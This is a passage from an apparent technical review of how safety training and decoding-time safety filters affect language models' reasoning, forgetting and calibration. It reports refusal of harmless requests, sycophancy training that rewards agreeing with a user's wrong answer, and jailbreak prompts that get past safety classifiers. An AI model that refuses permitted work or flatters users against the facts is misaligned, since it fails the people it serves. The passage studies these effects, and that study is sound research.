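| GSPO, a newer algorithm | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| Protecting selected weights | 69.7 | 67.3 |

Reinforcement learning also caused clear forgetting here, though less than supervised training did. The average score on 11 other benchmarks of general skills fell from 59.5% before training to 53.1% with GRPO and 50.9% with GSPO. Earlier studies may have missed this because they used older or narrower tasks, some of which the models had probably seen before.

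The penalty raised final accuracy by 3.7 points and reduced new learning by only 0.7 points, so Luo and colleagues' conclusion that it "fails to mitigate forgetting" is too strong for this model. Across the three model sizes they tested, though, the penalty always reduced new learning and did not consistently improve final accuracy.

The paper's own method, in the last row, records which weights moved most while the model learned each task and then discourages those weights from moving again. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights instead gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the choice of weights.

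A penalty can also limit what a model learns. Shen and colleagues point out that it keeps the model close to all of the base model's behavior, including its mistakes, and does not protect skills the model acquired after training began. In their mathematics runs, standard reinforcement learning collapsed at high learning rates, and the penalty did not reliably prevent this. A penalized model also gained less and forgot more than a replay model trained at twice the learning rate. The penalty worked better for programming, where the base model could already solve nearly every problem within 64 attempts and had little left to discover.

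For safety training, these findings suggest measuring divergence on the ordinary requests that developers want to leave alone, and not only on harmful prompts.

### The safety tax

Evidence on reasoning comes from fine-tuning that does aim to make models safer. *Safety Tax* examined three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, all built from the same Qwen model, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Reasoning training had made them better at hard problems but also more willing to answer harmful questions. *Safety Tax* then used supervised fine-tuning to try to restore their safety.

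It used two datasets of 1,000 harmful questions each. In DirectRefusal, the same short thought precedes every refusal. SafeChain contains long chains of reasoning that a DeepSeek model wrote. The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and the share of 1,000 other harmful questions that received a harmful answer. All figures are percentages.

| Model | GPQA before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain | Harmful answers before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
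|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.5 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMO | 49.5 | 34.8 | 41.4 | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

For s1.1, the study also used two mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy across all three benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 56.3% with SafeChain and to 32.5% with DirectRefusal. The DirectRefusal score is below the 40.8% that the original Qwen model scored before reasoning training. A likely explanation is that DirectRefusal trains the model to refuse harmful requests but also, through a thousand examples, to stop thinking after a few fixed words. If the model does the same on mathematics problems, its accuracy will fall sharply even though no rule forbids any mathematical answer. A control run on harmless questions with equally short thoughts would test this, but the main comparison does not include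 one.

The study interprets its results as a trade-off in which models become safer but worse at reasoning. The LIMO model does not fit that description well. Training it on SafeChain lowered its GPQA score by eight points without making it safer, since it gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

After training on SafeChain, the DeepSeek model answered only about two fewer questions correctly, perhaps because a larger DeepSeek model had written the data, but it also became only a little safer. Both changes could be small because the training altered this model less, or because there is a real trade-off between safety and accuracy. Results from one model and one dataset can't separate the two explanations.

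Jiang and colleagues, who built SafeChain, had reported the opposite result. According to *Safety Tax*, they found that training on SafeChain made models safer and even improved reasoning on some benchmarks. Both findings could be correct, because *Safety Tax* used only a subset of harmful examples, and the damage it measured varied from one to eight points across three models of the same size and origin. The damage therefore depends heavily on the combination of model and data.

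### Attempts to shrink the tax

The DeepSeek result suggests that safety data do less damage when they resemble the model's own writing. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had the model rewrite each example's reasoning and refusal in its own words, and kept the original text when a rewrite was too long or commented on the instructions. They then trained one copy of the model on the original data and another on the rewritten data. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning benchmarks.

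| Dataset | Accuracy after original data | Accuracy after rewritten data | Points still missing | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 9.1 | 77% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 13.7 | 20% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 15.5 | 58% |

Rewriting left safety practically unchanged with R1-ACT. With STAR-1, the average share of safe answers on three tests barely changed, and the share of harmful answers on a fourth test fell from 17.1% to 4.8%. With DirectRefusal, the average on the three tests fell from 99.5% to 96.3%, so part of the recovered reasoning there may reflect slightly weaker safety training. After rewriting, the model had still lost between 16% and 27% of its original accuracy.

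Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to a smaller gap between the data and the model's own distribution. As evidence, they report that reasoning deteriorated as they added more of the original data and recovered as they raised the proportion of rewritten examples. But rewriting also removes repetition. DirectRefusal repeats one fixed thought, and R1-ACT uses the same three steps in every example. Rewriting helped most with these two datasets and least with STAR-1, whose reasoning follows the details of a written policy. The model may therefore have benefited from more varied reasoning, whether or not it matched the model's own style.

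The benchmark scores also need caution, because some of the measured losses may be answers that ran out of space or that the grader could not read, rather than errors in reasoning. The untouched s1.1 model scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, half the 57.4% scored by an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. Answers were also limited to 5,000 tokens, including the model's thoughts.

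In the same study, ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively. Xie and colleagues infer that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. If so, much of the usual training on a thousand examples adds little safety but continues to change the weights.

A different approach leaves the data alone and changes the direction of each training step. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, first calculate how the weights would have to move to affect performance on small samples of general tasks. They then remove from each safety update the part that lies along those directions:

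new update = safety update − (its component along the general-task directions)

In a network with two weights, where general performance depends only on the first, a safety update might change the first weight by 3 and the second by 4. The method removes the 3 and keeps the 4. This leaves general performance unaffected, at least for very small steps, and preserves most of the safety update. Null-space constrained policy optimization similarly restricts the direction of updates in reinforcement learning.

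Sun and colleagues tested the method in two stages, supervised fine-tuning followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. The average gain over the original model rose from 34.0% to 42.7% for a Qwen model and from 19.7% to 33.0% for a Llama model. These averages combine safety and general scores, so they show a better overall balance but not how much of the tax remains. The method protects only abilities that the sample tasks represent, and only approximately, because real training steps are not infinitely small. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is approximate and that interference between updates is probably only one of several causes of the tax.

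### Unfamiliar data or rough training

If the rule itself does not cause these losses, the likely cause is training data unlike the model's own outputs. The clearest evidence comes from Shenfeld and colleagues' digit classifier. The task was simple enough for them to calculate the labels that achieve perfect accuracy with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. These labels follow the filtered distribution, which is the base model's probabilities with digits of the wrong parity removed. All three kinds of training they compared imposed the same rule and differed only in the choice among correct answers, yet supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, and supervised training on arbitrary correct labels caused much more.

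Another of their tests separated the effect of the data from that of the algorithm. They used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning, and it forgot no more than the reinforcement-learning model had. Chen and colleagues similarly fine-tuned models on answers that language models had produced during reinforcement learning, and found only slightly more forgetting than with reinforcement learning itself.

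But training on the model's own data does not always prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues also collected answers from the base model, discarded the wrong ones and trained on the rest. This method in theory targets the filtered distribution directly, but it caused severe forgetting. When the smallest Llama model learned general knowledge this way, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when it imitated a much larger model. Sampling may explain why the result differed from the digit experiment. That experiment had only ten possible outputs, so labels could represent the filtered distribution accurately, whereas five sampled answers to a prompt cannot represent the range of texts that a language model might write. A model that trains on those answers repeatedly may learn those particular texts instead. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then learned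 the new task less well.

Collecting fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data let the supervised models match or exceed their earlier accuracy on the new task with little or no forgetting. The benefit seems to come from data that resemble what the model would write at that point in training, rather than what it wrote before training began.

Some of the variety lost in reinforcement learning comes from the order of the training data, since late examples overwrite what the model learned from early ones. Shen and colleagues saved the successful answers from a reinforcement learning run and used them to train two fresh copies of the starting model, each in a single pass. One copy was trained on the answers in their original order, and the other on the same answers shuffled. The rule and the training settings were identical. In five of six comparisons, the copy trained in the original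 order solved fewer problems when given 64 attempts at each. For a Llama model learning to program, that copy solved 71.2% of the problems and the shuffled copy solved 77.6%.

These experiments suggest that the side effects come mostly from how the models were trained and little from the rule itself. Unfamiliar data explain a large part of the damage from supervised safety training, and training too long on a small, fixed set of examples probably explains much of the rest. Neither explains every side effect. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama models against jailbreaks on the models' own safe responses, and the models still began to refuse far more harmless prompts. Writing safety data in a model's own style may preserve its reasoning, but the model also needs harmless prompts with ordinary answers to learn where the rule stops applying.

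## Experiments on calibration

A ban on an answer that is sometimes correct should leave a model overconfident in the remaining answers, as in the three-answer example. Experimenters have often found overconfidence in trained models, but nearly always after training on human preferences or correct answers. Rescaling after a ban is only one possible cause of overconfidence.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

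The best-known evidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave the model multiple-choice questions from part of MMLU and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer, A to D. The pretrained model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007, so its confidence was off by less than one percentage point on average. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074, about ten times as high.

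These plots cover the model's confidence in all four options, while most later studies score only the chosen one, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. A model that always gives one option 100% confidence and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0.20 for its chosen answers but 0.10 across all four options.

GPT-4's post-training used human ratings to reward answers that followed the user's intent. It also used extra safety prompts and automatic graders to reward refusals of harmful requests and penalize refusals of harmless ones. OpenAI published no calibration figure for a version trained without the safety part, so nobody can tell how much that part contributed to the change in calibration. It is unlikely that the change came from removing forbidden outputs and rescaling the remaining probabilities. Safety rules rarely forbid any of the four answer letters in an exam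 question, so this filtering would have left the pretrained probabilities almost unchanged.

### Overconfidence after preference training

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studied four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found that all four were overconfident on multiple-choice questions. Three of them had been trained with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers and no separate reward model. The paper lists the fourth, Vicuna, as trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but Vicuna's developers had only fine-tuned it on conversations that users had shared.

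Xiao and colleagues attribute this to *preference collapse*. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, a faithful model would choose it about 70% of the time, but preference training pushes the share toward 100%. They argue that the same tendency carries over to exam questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. This fits the theory of how gradient steps favor the leading answer. But the study did not vary the strength of preference training, so it does not test the explanation directly. Vicuna's overconfidence must have another cause, since that model had no preference training.

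To repair the models, the researchers fine-tuned them on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with correct answers and tested them on 2,000 others. They compared this with *temperature scaling*, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number before the softmax. Temperature scaling can make all the probabilities more or less extreme but never changes which answer ranks first.

| Model | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, fine-tuning | Accuracy before → after fine-tuning |
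|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3% → 64.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4% → 44.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1% → 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3% → 65.1% |

Fine-tuning removed between 65% and 88% of the calibration error and slightly raised accuracy. It also lowered every model's ECE on science questions from outside the training data. A single temperature removed roughly half of the error on the original questions, so a large part of the error came from uniformly exaggerating differences the model had already learned. On the science questions, the same temperatures removed only 12% of OLMo's error and 25% of Mistral's.

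A low ECE alone would have been a poor target. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model only to reduce its ECE, it ended up guessing at random, with 25% accuracy and almost perfect calibration.

The researchers overstate their findings when they call poor calibration a "universal issue" across aligned models. They chose these four models partly because the models were badly calibrated, and they found that Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B was decently calibrated. After the repair, the models' scores on tests of conversation quality barely changed, but the study did not measure refusals, which fine-tuning on harmless data has weakened in many other models. The repair therefore needs a safety check before developers rely on it.

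### Why rewards sharpen a model's probabilities

Wagner and Abend use a coin that lands heads 60% of the time to show why training for correct answers can produce overconfidence. A model rewarded for correct guesses does best by always answering heads, whereas maximum-likelihood training on the observed tosses leads it to give heads a probability of 0.6. A KL penalty reduces the reward's effect but doesn't remove it. If the model starts out calibrated, the optimal probability for heads is 0.92 when the penalty's coefficient β is 0.1 and practically 1 when β is 0.001. This *sharpening* occurs without a ban on either answer.

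*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) makes the same argument in general form and tests it by training Qwen3-4B in different ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning cut the model's average ECE over seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034, while GRPO and DPO made its confidence less reliable. Because the data were the same, the difference points to the training objective. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that supervised fine-tuning can repair miscalibration, but not how much of it the earlier reinforcement learning caused.

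*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked how a model's confidence changed during training. As Qwen3-8B was trained on mathematics with GRPO, its average confidence on problems from a 2024 competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became more confident even in wrong answers. Near-certainty would be justified on the training problems if the model had learned to solve them all, but on new problems its confidence rose more than its accuracy did.

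Pretraining discourages miscalibration. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, consider a model that is 70% confident on certain questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of its most likely answers would reduce its prediction error, and they argue that pretraining usually makes such easy improvements. This works only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

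The experiments measured calibration in models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters by sampling many answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. Pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated, and neither were pretrained models that reasoned step by step before answering. Because step-by-step reasoning can make calibration fail without any reward or ban, a fair comparison must keep the style of answer the same.

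The conversational format may contribute too. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

Not every post-trained model becomes sharply overconfident. In Xie, Liu and Yao's tests, GLM-4 had an average ECE of only 0.04 on four classification tasks, while the smaller Gemma 3 model had 0.25. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) found similar variation in the share of questions on which ten sampled answers all meant the same thing. This share was 1% for the pretrained Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the instruction-tuned version, but only 5.5% for a small Llama model and 1% for a Mistral model. When all ten answers agree, their agreement can't be used to tell which questions the model is likely to get wrong, though token probabilities still helped a little in those cases.

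Liu also found almost no such repetition (0.5%) in a Tulu 3 model closely related to the one Xiao and colleagues found badly overconfident. A model can therefore give varied answers to open questions and still be far too confident in its answers to multiple-choice questions.

### A reward for agreeing with the user

Preference training changes many habits at once. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tried to isolate one of them, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Sahoo compared three versions of Qwen3-8B:

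- the original model
- a control fine-tuned on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers
- a version trained with GRPO on prompts that contained a planted wrong answer

The reward was 1 for agreeing with the planted answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, with a bonus of up to 0.5 for confident language. Training lasted 750 steps with a β of 0.1. All three versions then answered the same 1,000 MMLU questions across five subjects. Sahoo measured each version's confidence from the probabilities it gave the four answer letters.

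| Version | ECE (95% interval) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.097 (0.075 to 0.126) | 55.6% |
| Neutral control | 0.099 (0.081 to 0.130) | 53.9% |
| Trained to agree | 0.103 (0.082 to 0.135) | 54.9% |

The ECE of the agreeing model was 0.006 higher than the original's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Despite the title, the experiment found no collapse. Judging from the widths of the intervals, an increase of more than about 0.04 is unlikely, but a smaller one could have gone undetected.

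The treatment may also have been too weak. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo suggests that earlier instruction tuning had made it resistant. The "base model" was therefore not purely pretrained, and any sharpening from its earlier training was already present in all three versions.

Sahoo then applied *matrix scaling*, a more flexible relative of temperature scaling that can also change which answer ranks first. Fitted on 200 questions, it reduced the agreeing model's ECE on the other 800 from 0.107 to 0.042, and the control's to 0.037. The original model's ECE after scaling was 0.060. Sahoo interprets the 0.005 gap between the agreeing model and the control as damage that rescaling cannot undo. The original model's result contradicts this interpretation, because that model never received the treatment and still had the highest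 ECE of the three.

### Choosing from a fixed list

Restricting a model to a list of answers is much closer to a hard constraint. In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) asked open models to sort texts into categories, such as the topic of a message or the intent of a bank customer. Each of the five datasets had between 3 and 151 labels. Some runs let the models write freely, while others masked every token that could not continue a valid label. The table gives averages for nine models.

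| Form of the answer | Accuracy, free | Accuracy, masked | ECE, masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full label | 72.4% | 72.3% | 0.223 |
| Full label in JSON | 72.3% | 71.5% | 0.222 |
| Single-token code | 67.1% | 66.7% | 0.256 |
| Single-token code in JSON | 68.6% | 68.3% | 0.247 |

The mask lowered accuracy by less than one point in every row. Replacing the labels with single-token codes, such as letters, lowered it by between three and six points with or without the mask. Switching from free text to masked letters reduced accuracy from 72.4% to 66.7%. An engineer might blame the mask for this drop, but almost all of it came from replacing the labels. Models are known to be biased toward particular option letters, which may be part of the reason.

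Two of Cook and Song's scoring methods also show how masking affects calibration, though Cook and Song do not compare them for this purpose. One divides the base model's probability for each complete label by the total for all labels, which gives the filtered distribution. The other rescales the probabilities at every token and multiplies the results, which gives the distribution that masking produces. For full labels in plain text, both have an accuracy of 72.3%, an ECE of 0.223 and a Brier score of 0.232, so masking's distortion did no measurable harm to calibration here. This is probably because the model nearly always finishes a valid label once it has begun one, which makes the completion probabilities nearly equal.

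The high ECE in every row probably reflects sharpening more than the restriction. With masked JSON, for instance, Gemma 4 31B had an accuracy of 80.2% and an ECE of 0.190. At that accuracy, 100% confidence in every label would have given an ECE of 0.198, so Gemma was almost as overconfident as it could be. Qwen 3.5 9B had an ECE of only 0.053 when masked labels were scored differently, so neither the mask nor the list makes a high ECE unavoidable.

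Rescaling a model's probabilities over a list of allowed answers can make its confidence more useful. A model might give "B" a probability of 0.30 and "A" 0.02, with most of the rest on openings such as "The answer is". Its raw confidence in B looks low, but B has 94% of the probability given to the two letters. Xie, Liu and Yao found that rescaled confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones better than raw probabilities did in every model and task they tested.

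Both studies used informative constraints. The correct label was always on the list, and the largest dataset had a label for requests that fit no other category. Neither study therefore tests what happens when a constraint removes the correct answer, which is how a safety ban would probably damage calibration.

### When a model states its confidence

Users rarely see token probabilities, but they can ask a model how sure it is. Wagner and Abend recommend this, but newer results on the calibration of models' answers to this question are mixed. Cook and Song obtained their lowest average ECE, 0.150, when models chose from five phrases ranging from "not at all confident" to "completely confident". But these ratings were a poor guide to which answers were right. A randomly chosen correct answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one 64% of the time (counting ties as half), compared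 with 76% for token probabilities under the mask.

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token confidence on the same items. For Gemma-3-4B, which answered only 15.7% of questions correctly, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.497 for token probabilities and 0.783 for stated confidence. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that the calibration gap between the two measures depends on language. They were about equally well calibrated on English exam questions, but in African languages the ECE was 0.429 for token probabilities and 0.561 for stated confidence.

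Some of the disagreement among studies comes from measurement. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the setup of a comparison can change which measure looks better, even when the answers are the same. The network may also process stated confidence separately from factual recall. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced stated confidence to a compact set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that respond little to whether the answer is correct. The components that retrieve facts start in earlier layers. If this holds generally, a developer could fix token probabilities without making the stated numbers any less inflated.

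### Separating the causes

The three-answer example shows how renormalization, sharpening and a gap in stated confidence differ. In each row below, the answers are correct 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

| What happened | First answer | Second | Third | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (calibrated model) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | – |
| Renormalization after a ban on the third answer | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | multiplying by the safe mass, 0.80 |
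| Sharpening (probabilities squared, then rescaled) | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 | a temperature of 2 |
| Inflated statement ("I am 90% sure") | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | correcting the stated number |

Renormalizing after a ban and sharpening raise the top answer's probability by similar amounts, so an ECE based on the top answer barely distinguishes them. The odds between allowed answers show the difference more clearly, because a ban leaves the first answer 5/3 times as likely as the second, while sharpening raises the ratio to 25/9.

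The repairs also give different results. After the ban, no finite temperature can lower the first answer's probability to 0.5. An infinite temperature would, but it would also raise the second answer's probability to 0.5, although that answer is correct only 30% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities by the safe mass restores the right confidence in both allowed answers and leaves 0.20 for banned answers.

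Sahoo's experiment and the studies of GPT-4, preference training and mathematical rewards mainly concern sharpening. Cook and Song's masked labels involve renormalization, but earlier training had probably already sharpened their models' probabilities. The comparisons of token and stated confidence concern how a model reports its confidence. The poor credible intervals under truncated priors come from restricting weights, which none of these language-model studies did.

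None of the studies isolates the effect of a hard safety constraint. The closest evidence is from *The Alignment Veto* (2025), which tested the cultural knowledge of 26 models at different stages of training. Alignment training made models refuse more questions but did not lower the accuracy of the answers they gave. The study interprets this as a sign that training suppresses knowledge without erasing it. That is plausible, but accuracy could also not fall because the models refused questions they would have got wrong.

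Refusals can hide poor calibration. Suppose a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 81 of 90 ordinary questions right but only 4 of 10 sensitive ones. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05. If it then refuses the sensitive questions, its ECE falls to zero, although its confidence in the remaining answers has not changed.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) treats false refusal as miscalibration, in which the model overestimates the chance that a harmless prompt is harmful. This explains some refusals, such as when a word like "kill" triggers one in an innocent question. But a perfectly calibrated model might still refuse whenever the risk exceeds 10%, because it gives heavy weight to avoiding harm. Nine out of ten prompts at that threshold would be harmless, and refusing them would reflect a choice about acceptable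 risk rather than a mistaken probability.

### An experiment that would isolate a safety ban

A suitable experiment would start from a pretrained model that is well calibrated on questions with known answers. The rule should sometimes forbid the correct one. Medical questions with a ban on recommending opioids would work, as would Cook and Song's task with one label deleted from the list but not from the test data. The researchers would compare six versions of the model:

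- the unchanged model
- the model with exact filtering over complete answers
- the model with token masking
- a model fine-tuned with rewards to obey the ban
- a model fine-tuned in the same way to obey a harmless rule, such as a ban on a punctuation mark
- a model with filtering that removes only answers known to be wrong

Each version of the model would answer the same questions, some on topics the ban covers and some on unrelated topics. The researchers would record token probabilities and stated confidence for each question, and they would count refusals separately instead of dropping the refused questions.

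Theory predicts that filtering will multiply the model's confidence in each allowed answer by 1/A, where A is the safe mass, so confidence will not change when A is one. Any further change in the model fine-tuned to obey the ban would come from training. The cause would be reward training in general if the model fine-tuned on punctuation showed the same change, and something about learning the safety rule if it did not.

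The test would need many questions, because with 1,000 Sahoo could measure each ECE only to within about 0.026. With 10,000, the margin of error would fall to about 0.008. That is small enough to detect the increase of a few hundredths that a ban would cause if it removed a few percent of the model's probability on typical questions.

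## Safety limits in experiments and deployed systems

A program can check whether an answer recommends morphine, but no program can decide with certainty whether a paragraph about chemistry would help someone make a poison. For rules about harm, developers therefore train a *safety classifier*, a model that estimates how likely a request or answer is to be harmful, and block whatever scores above a threshold. The safe set is then the set of outputs the classifier accepts, so it includes harmful answers the classifier misses and leaves out harmless ones it flags by mistake.

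### Conditioning on a verdict

Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, define the filtered distribution in exactly these terms, so the safe mass A becomes the probability that the classifier accepts an answer from the base model. Flagged answers have probability zero, but harmful answers do not. Suppose a share h of the base model's answers is harmful, and the classifier catches a share d of these and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. Then

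A = h × (1 − d) + (1 − h) × (1 − f)

harmful share of accepted answers = h × (1 − d) / A

The table shows the result for a classifier that catches 95% of harmful answers and flags 2% of harmless ones.

| | Mildly risky prompt | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers from the base model | 10% | 90% |
| Probability of acceptance, A | 0.887 | 0.143 |
| Harmful answers if the system resamples until one passes | 0.6% | 31% |
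| Harmful answers if the system refuses after one flag | 0.5% | 4.5% |

Resampling divides the probability of each answer that passes the classifier by A, so on the jailbreak it makes every harmful answer the classifier misses seven times as likely. The system keeps sampling until an answer passes, and many of the answers that pass are harmful. A fixed refusal is a larger change than resampling, measured by KL divergence, but it can be much safer when the classifier is fallible. The calculation assumes that the classifier misses the same share of harmful answers on both prompts. A jailbreak that also confused the classifier would let more harmful answers through under either policy.

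### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which one in a thousand is harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and flags only 0.5% of the harmless ones. The service then blocks 950 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones, so 84% of the blocked requests are harmless. If only one request in ten thousand is harmful, that share rises to 98%. There are so many more harmless requests than harmful ones that even a small error rate blocks more harmless requests than harmful ones. With one harmful request in a thousand, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1% before harmful requests made up half of those blocked.

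The same classifier sounds much better described as stopping 95% of harmful requests and flagging only one harmless request in 200. Which description matters depends on what happens after a flag. A developer who suspends flagged users' accounts should worry that 84% of flagged requests are harmless, while one who only shows a refusal message can reasonably focus on the one in 200.

An overall false-alarm rate can also hide large differences between users. Suppose the classifier blocks 0.5% of all harmless requests, and laboratory biology accounts for 1% of those requests but 60% of the false alarms. The classifier then blocks 30% of harmless biology requests and only about 0.2% of the others, so a biologist would find the service close to unusable.

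### Guarantees during decoding

Several methods with mathematical guarantees enforce a safety limit while the model generates its answer. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give each answer a safety budget. A *cost model*, which scores text for harmfulness, deducts from the budget as the answer grows. Their system, InferenceGuard, draws 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, keeps the best quarter, and extends those. A second small network predicts which unfinished answers will end within budget.

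The table compares the method with others on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a standard safety dataset. Alpaca-7B has had no safety training, while Beaver-7B has. The reward is a helpfulness score from a separate model.

| Method | Alpaca: within budget | Reward | Seconds per answer | Beaver: within budget | Reward | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.1 | 75.9% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
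| Best of 200 complete answers | 60.1% | 7.51 | 58 | 97.8% | 9.01 | 58 |
| Steering each token by cost | 81.6% | 0.19 | 78 | 98.4% | 0.01 | 90 |
| InferenceGuard | 91.0% | 6.81 | 71 | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

InferenceGuard improved both safety and reward, but it took 30 to 65 times as long as the base model. Steering each token only by a safety penalty also made most answers safe, but it made them useless. For example, when asked how to attack a bank's computers, Alpaca with this method began, "There has yet, to date, been nobody who has demonstrated any knowledge", and continued in the same way.

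The safe mass also varied greatly between prompts. Alpaca stayed within budget in 29.5% of its answers overall, but choosing the best of 500 answers per prompt raised the rate only to 65.7%. This selection puts answers within budget ahead of all others, so for about a third of the prompts, apparently none of the 500 answers was within budget. The safe mass for most of those prompts must have been well below 1%, which would make resampling impractical.

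The guarantee of "almost sure" safety comes from an objective that assigns an infinite cost to any answer that exhausts its budget. A policy with a finite expected cost must therefore give such answers a total probability of zero. The guarantee applies to the best possible policy and assumes that a policy with a finite expected cost exists. The actual search examines a limited number of continuations, which is why 9% of Alpaca's answers still exceeded the budget. The theory also assumes that costs are never negative, so that a spent budget can't be restored, but the cost model's average scores in these tests were often below zero. The same cost model both steered the search and graded the results, so Beaver's 100% means only that this model flagged no violations. A human reader might have found some.

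Kang and colleagues check an answer one claim at a time. Their system pauses where a sentence is likely to end and has a classifier read the answer so far. If the classifier flags the text, the system deletes the latest claim and generates another. In tests on jailbreak prompts, this took less than five seconds per answer with cached computations, while generating ten complete answers and picking the safest took more than 40 seconds.

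Kang and colleagues' main guarantee is a statistical upper limit on the average risk in future use. To compute it, the developer generates answers to a sample of calibration prompts and averages the classifier's risk scores. If 300 calibration answers all had a risk of zero, the average future risk would be at most 1% with 95% confidence. The limit applies only if future prompts resemble the calibration prompts, and it covers only the risk that the classifier reports. Kang and colleagues did not measure helpfulness, so a system that refused everything could have passed their tests.

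They also offer a proof that redrawing the claims reproduces the filtered distribution, but the proof is wrong in general because redrawing rescales probabilities locally, as token masking does.

Some methods avoid classifiers altogether. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, try to stop models from reproducing copyrighted text. They run a strong model, which may have memorized protected books, alongside a small model trained only on openly licensed text. At each step the system samples from a blend of the two:

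blend(v) = small(v)^w × strong(v)^(1 − w) / Z

The method picks the lowest weight w that keeps the blend's KL divergence from the small model within a budget. Unused budget carries over to later steps, and a prompt that looks like memorized text starts with a smaller budget.

With Llama 3.1 70B as the strong model, the method removed at least 75% of the measured copying above the small model's level. At that level of protection, 53% of the facts in its biographies were correct, compared with 44% for the best competing method and 9% for the small model alone. Generation took only about 1.1 times as long. Preserving facts is difficult because the small model does not know most of them, so stating them also uses up some of the budget. He et al. found that the two models diverge more on passages from protected books than on biographies or new stories, which is why the method can suppress copying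 without losing as much knowledge.

The guarantee limits the total divergence from the small model, which is much weaker than a ban on copying. Suppose the small model gives a 50-token passage a probability of e^−150, and the divergence budget is 100 nats, or 0.5 for each of 200 tokens. That limit alone would allow the system to reproduce the passage in about two thirds of its outputs. A budget of 20 nats would still allow it in about 14%. The actual method is stricter because it releases the budget gradually. The guarantee also depends on the small model not having learned protected text.

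For program code, a proof can take the place of a classifier. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) uses an *attribute grammar*, whose rules also track facts such as whether a variable could be zero. Before the system accepts a token, an automated solver checks whether the program can still be finished without any of three errors in the language C: dividing by zero, following a null pointer, and reading a variable that has no value yet. If the solver proves that no such completion exists, the mask removes the token.

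With a perfect solver, the method would accept a token exactly when a correct program could still follow. But in tests with the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama model, 22% to 25% of the checks timed out after five seconds. The system let those tokens through, so the guarantee did not strictly apply. A later check could reveal an error, but the system could not go back and fix it. Rejecting every token that the solver can't check in time would be safer, but it would also block correct programs. Developers face the same trade-off between missed violations and false alarms when they set the threshold of a safety classifier.

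Even the checks that approved a token typically took one to two seconds. The rules also leave out most of how memory works, so an approved program can still read beyond the end of an array. Maghera and colleagues also saw the usual weakness of masking. Once the model had written the symbol that follows a pointer, it was almost always too late to add the required safety check.

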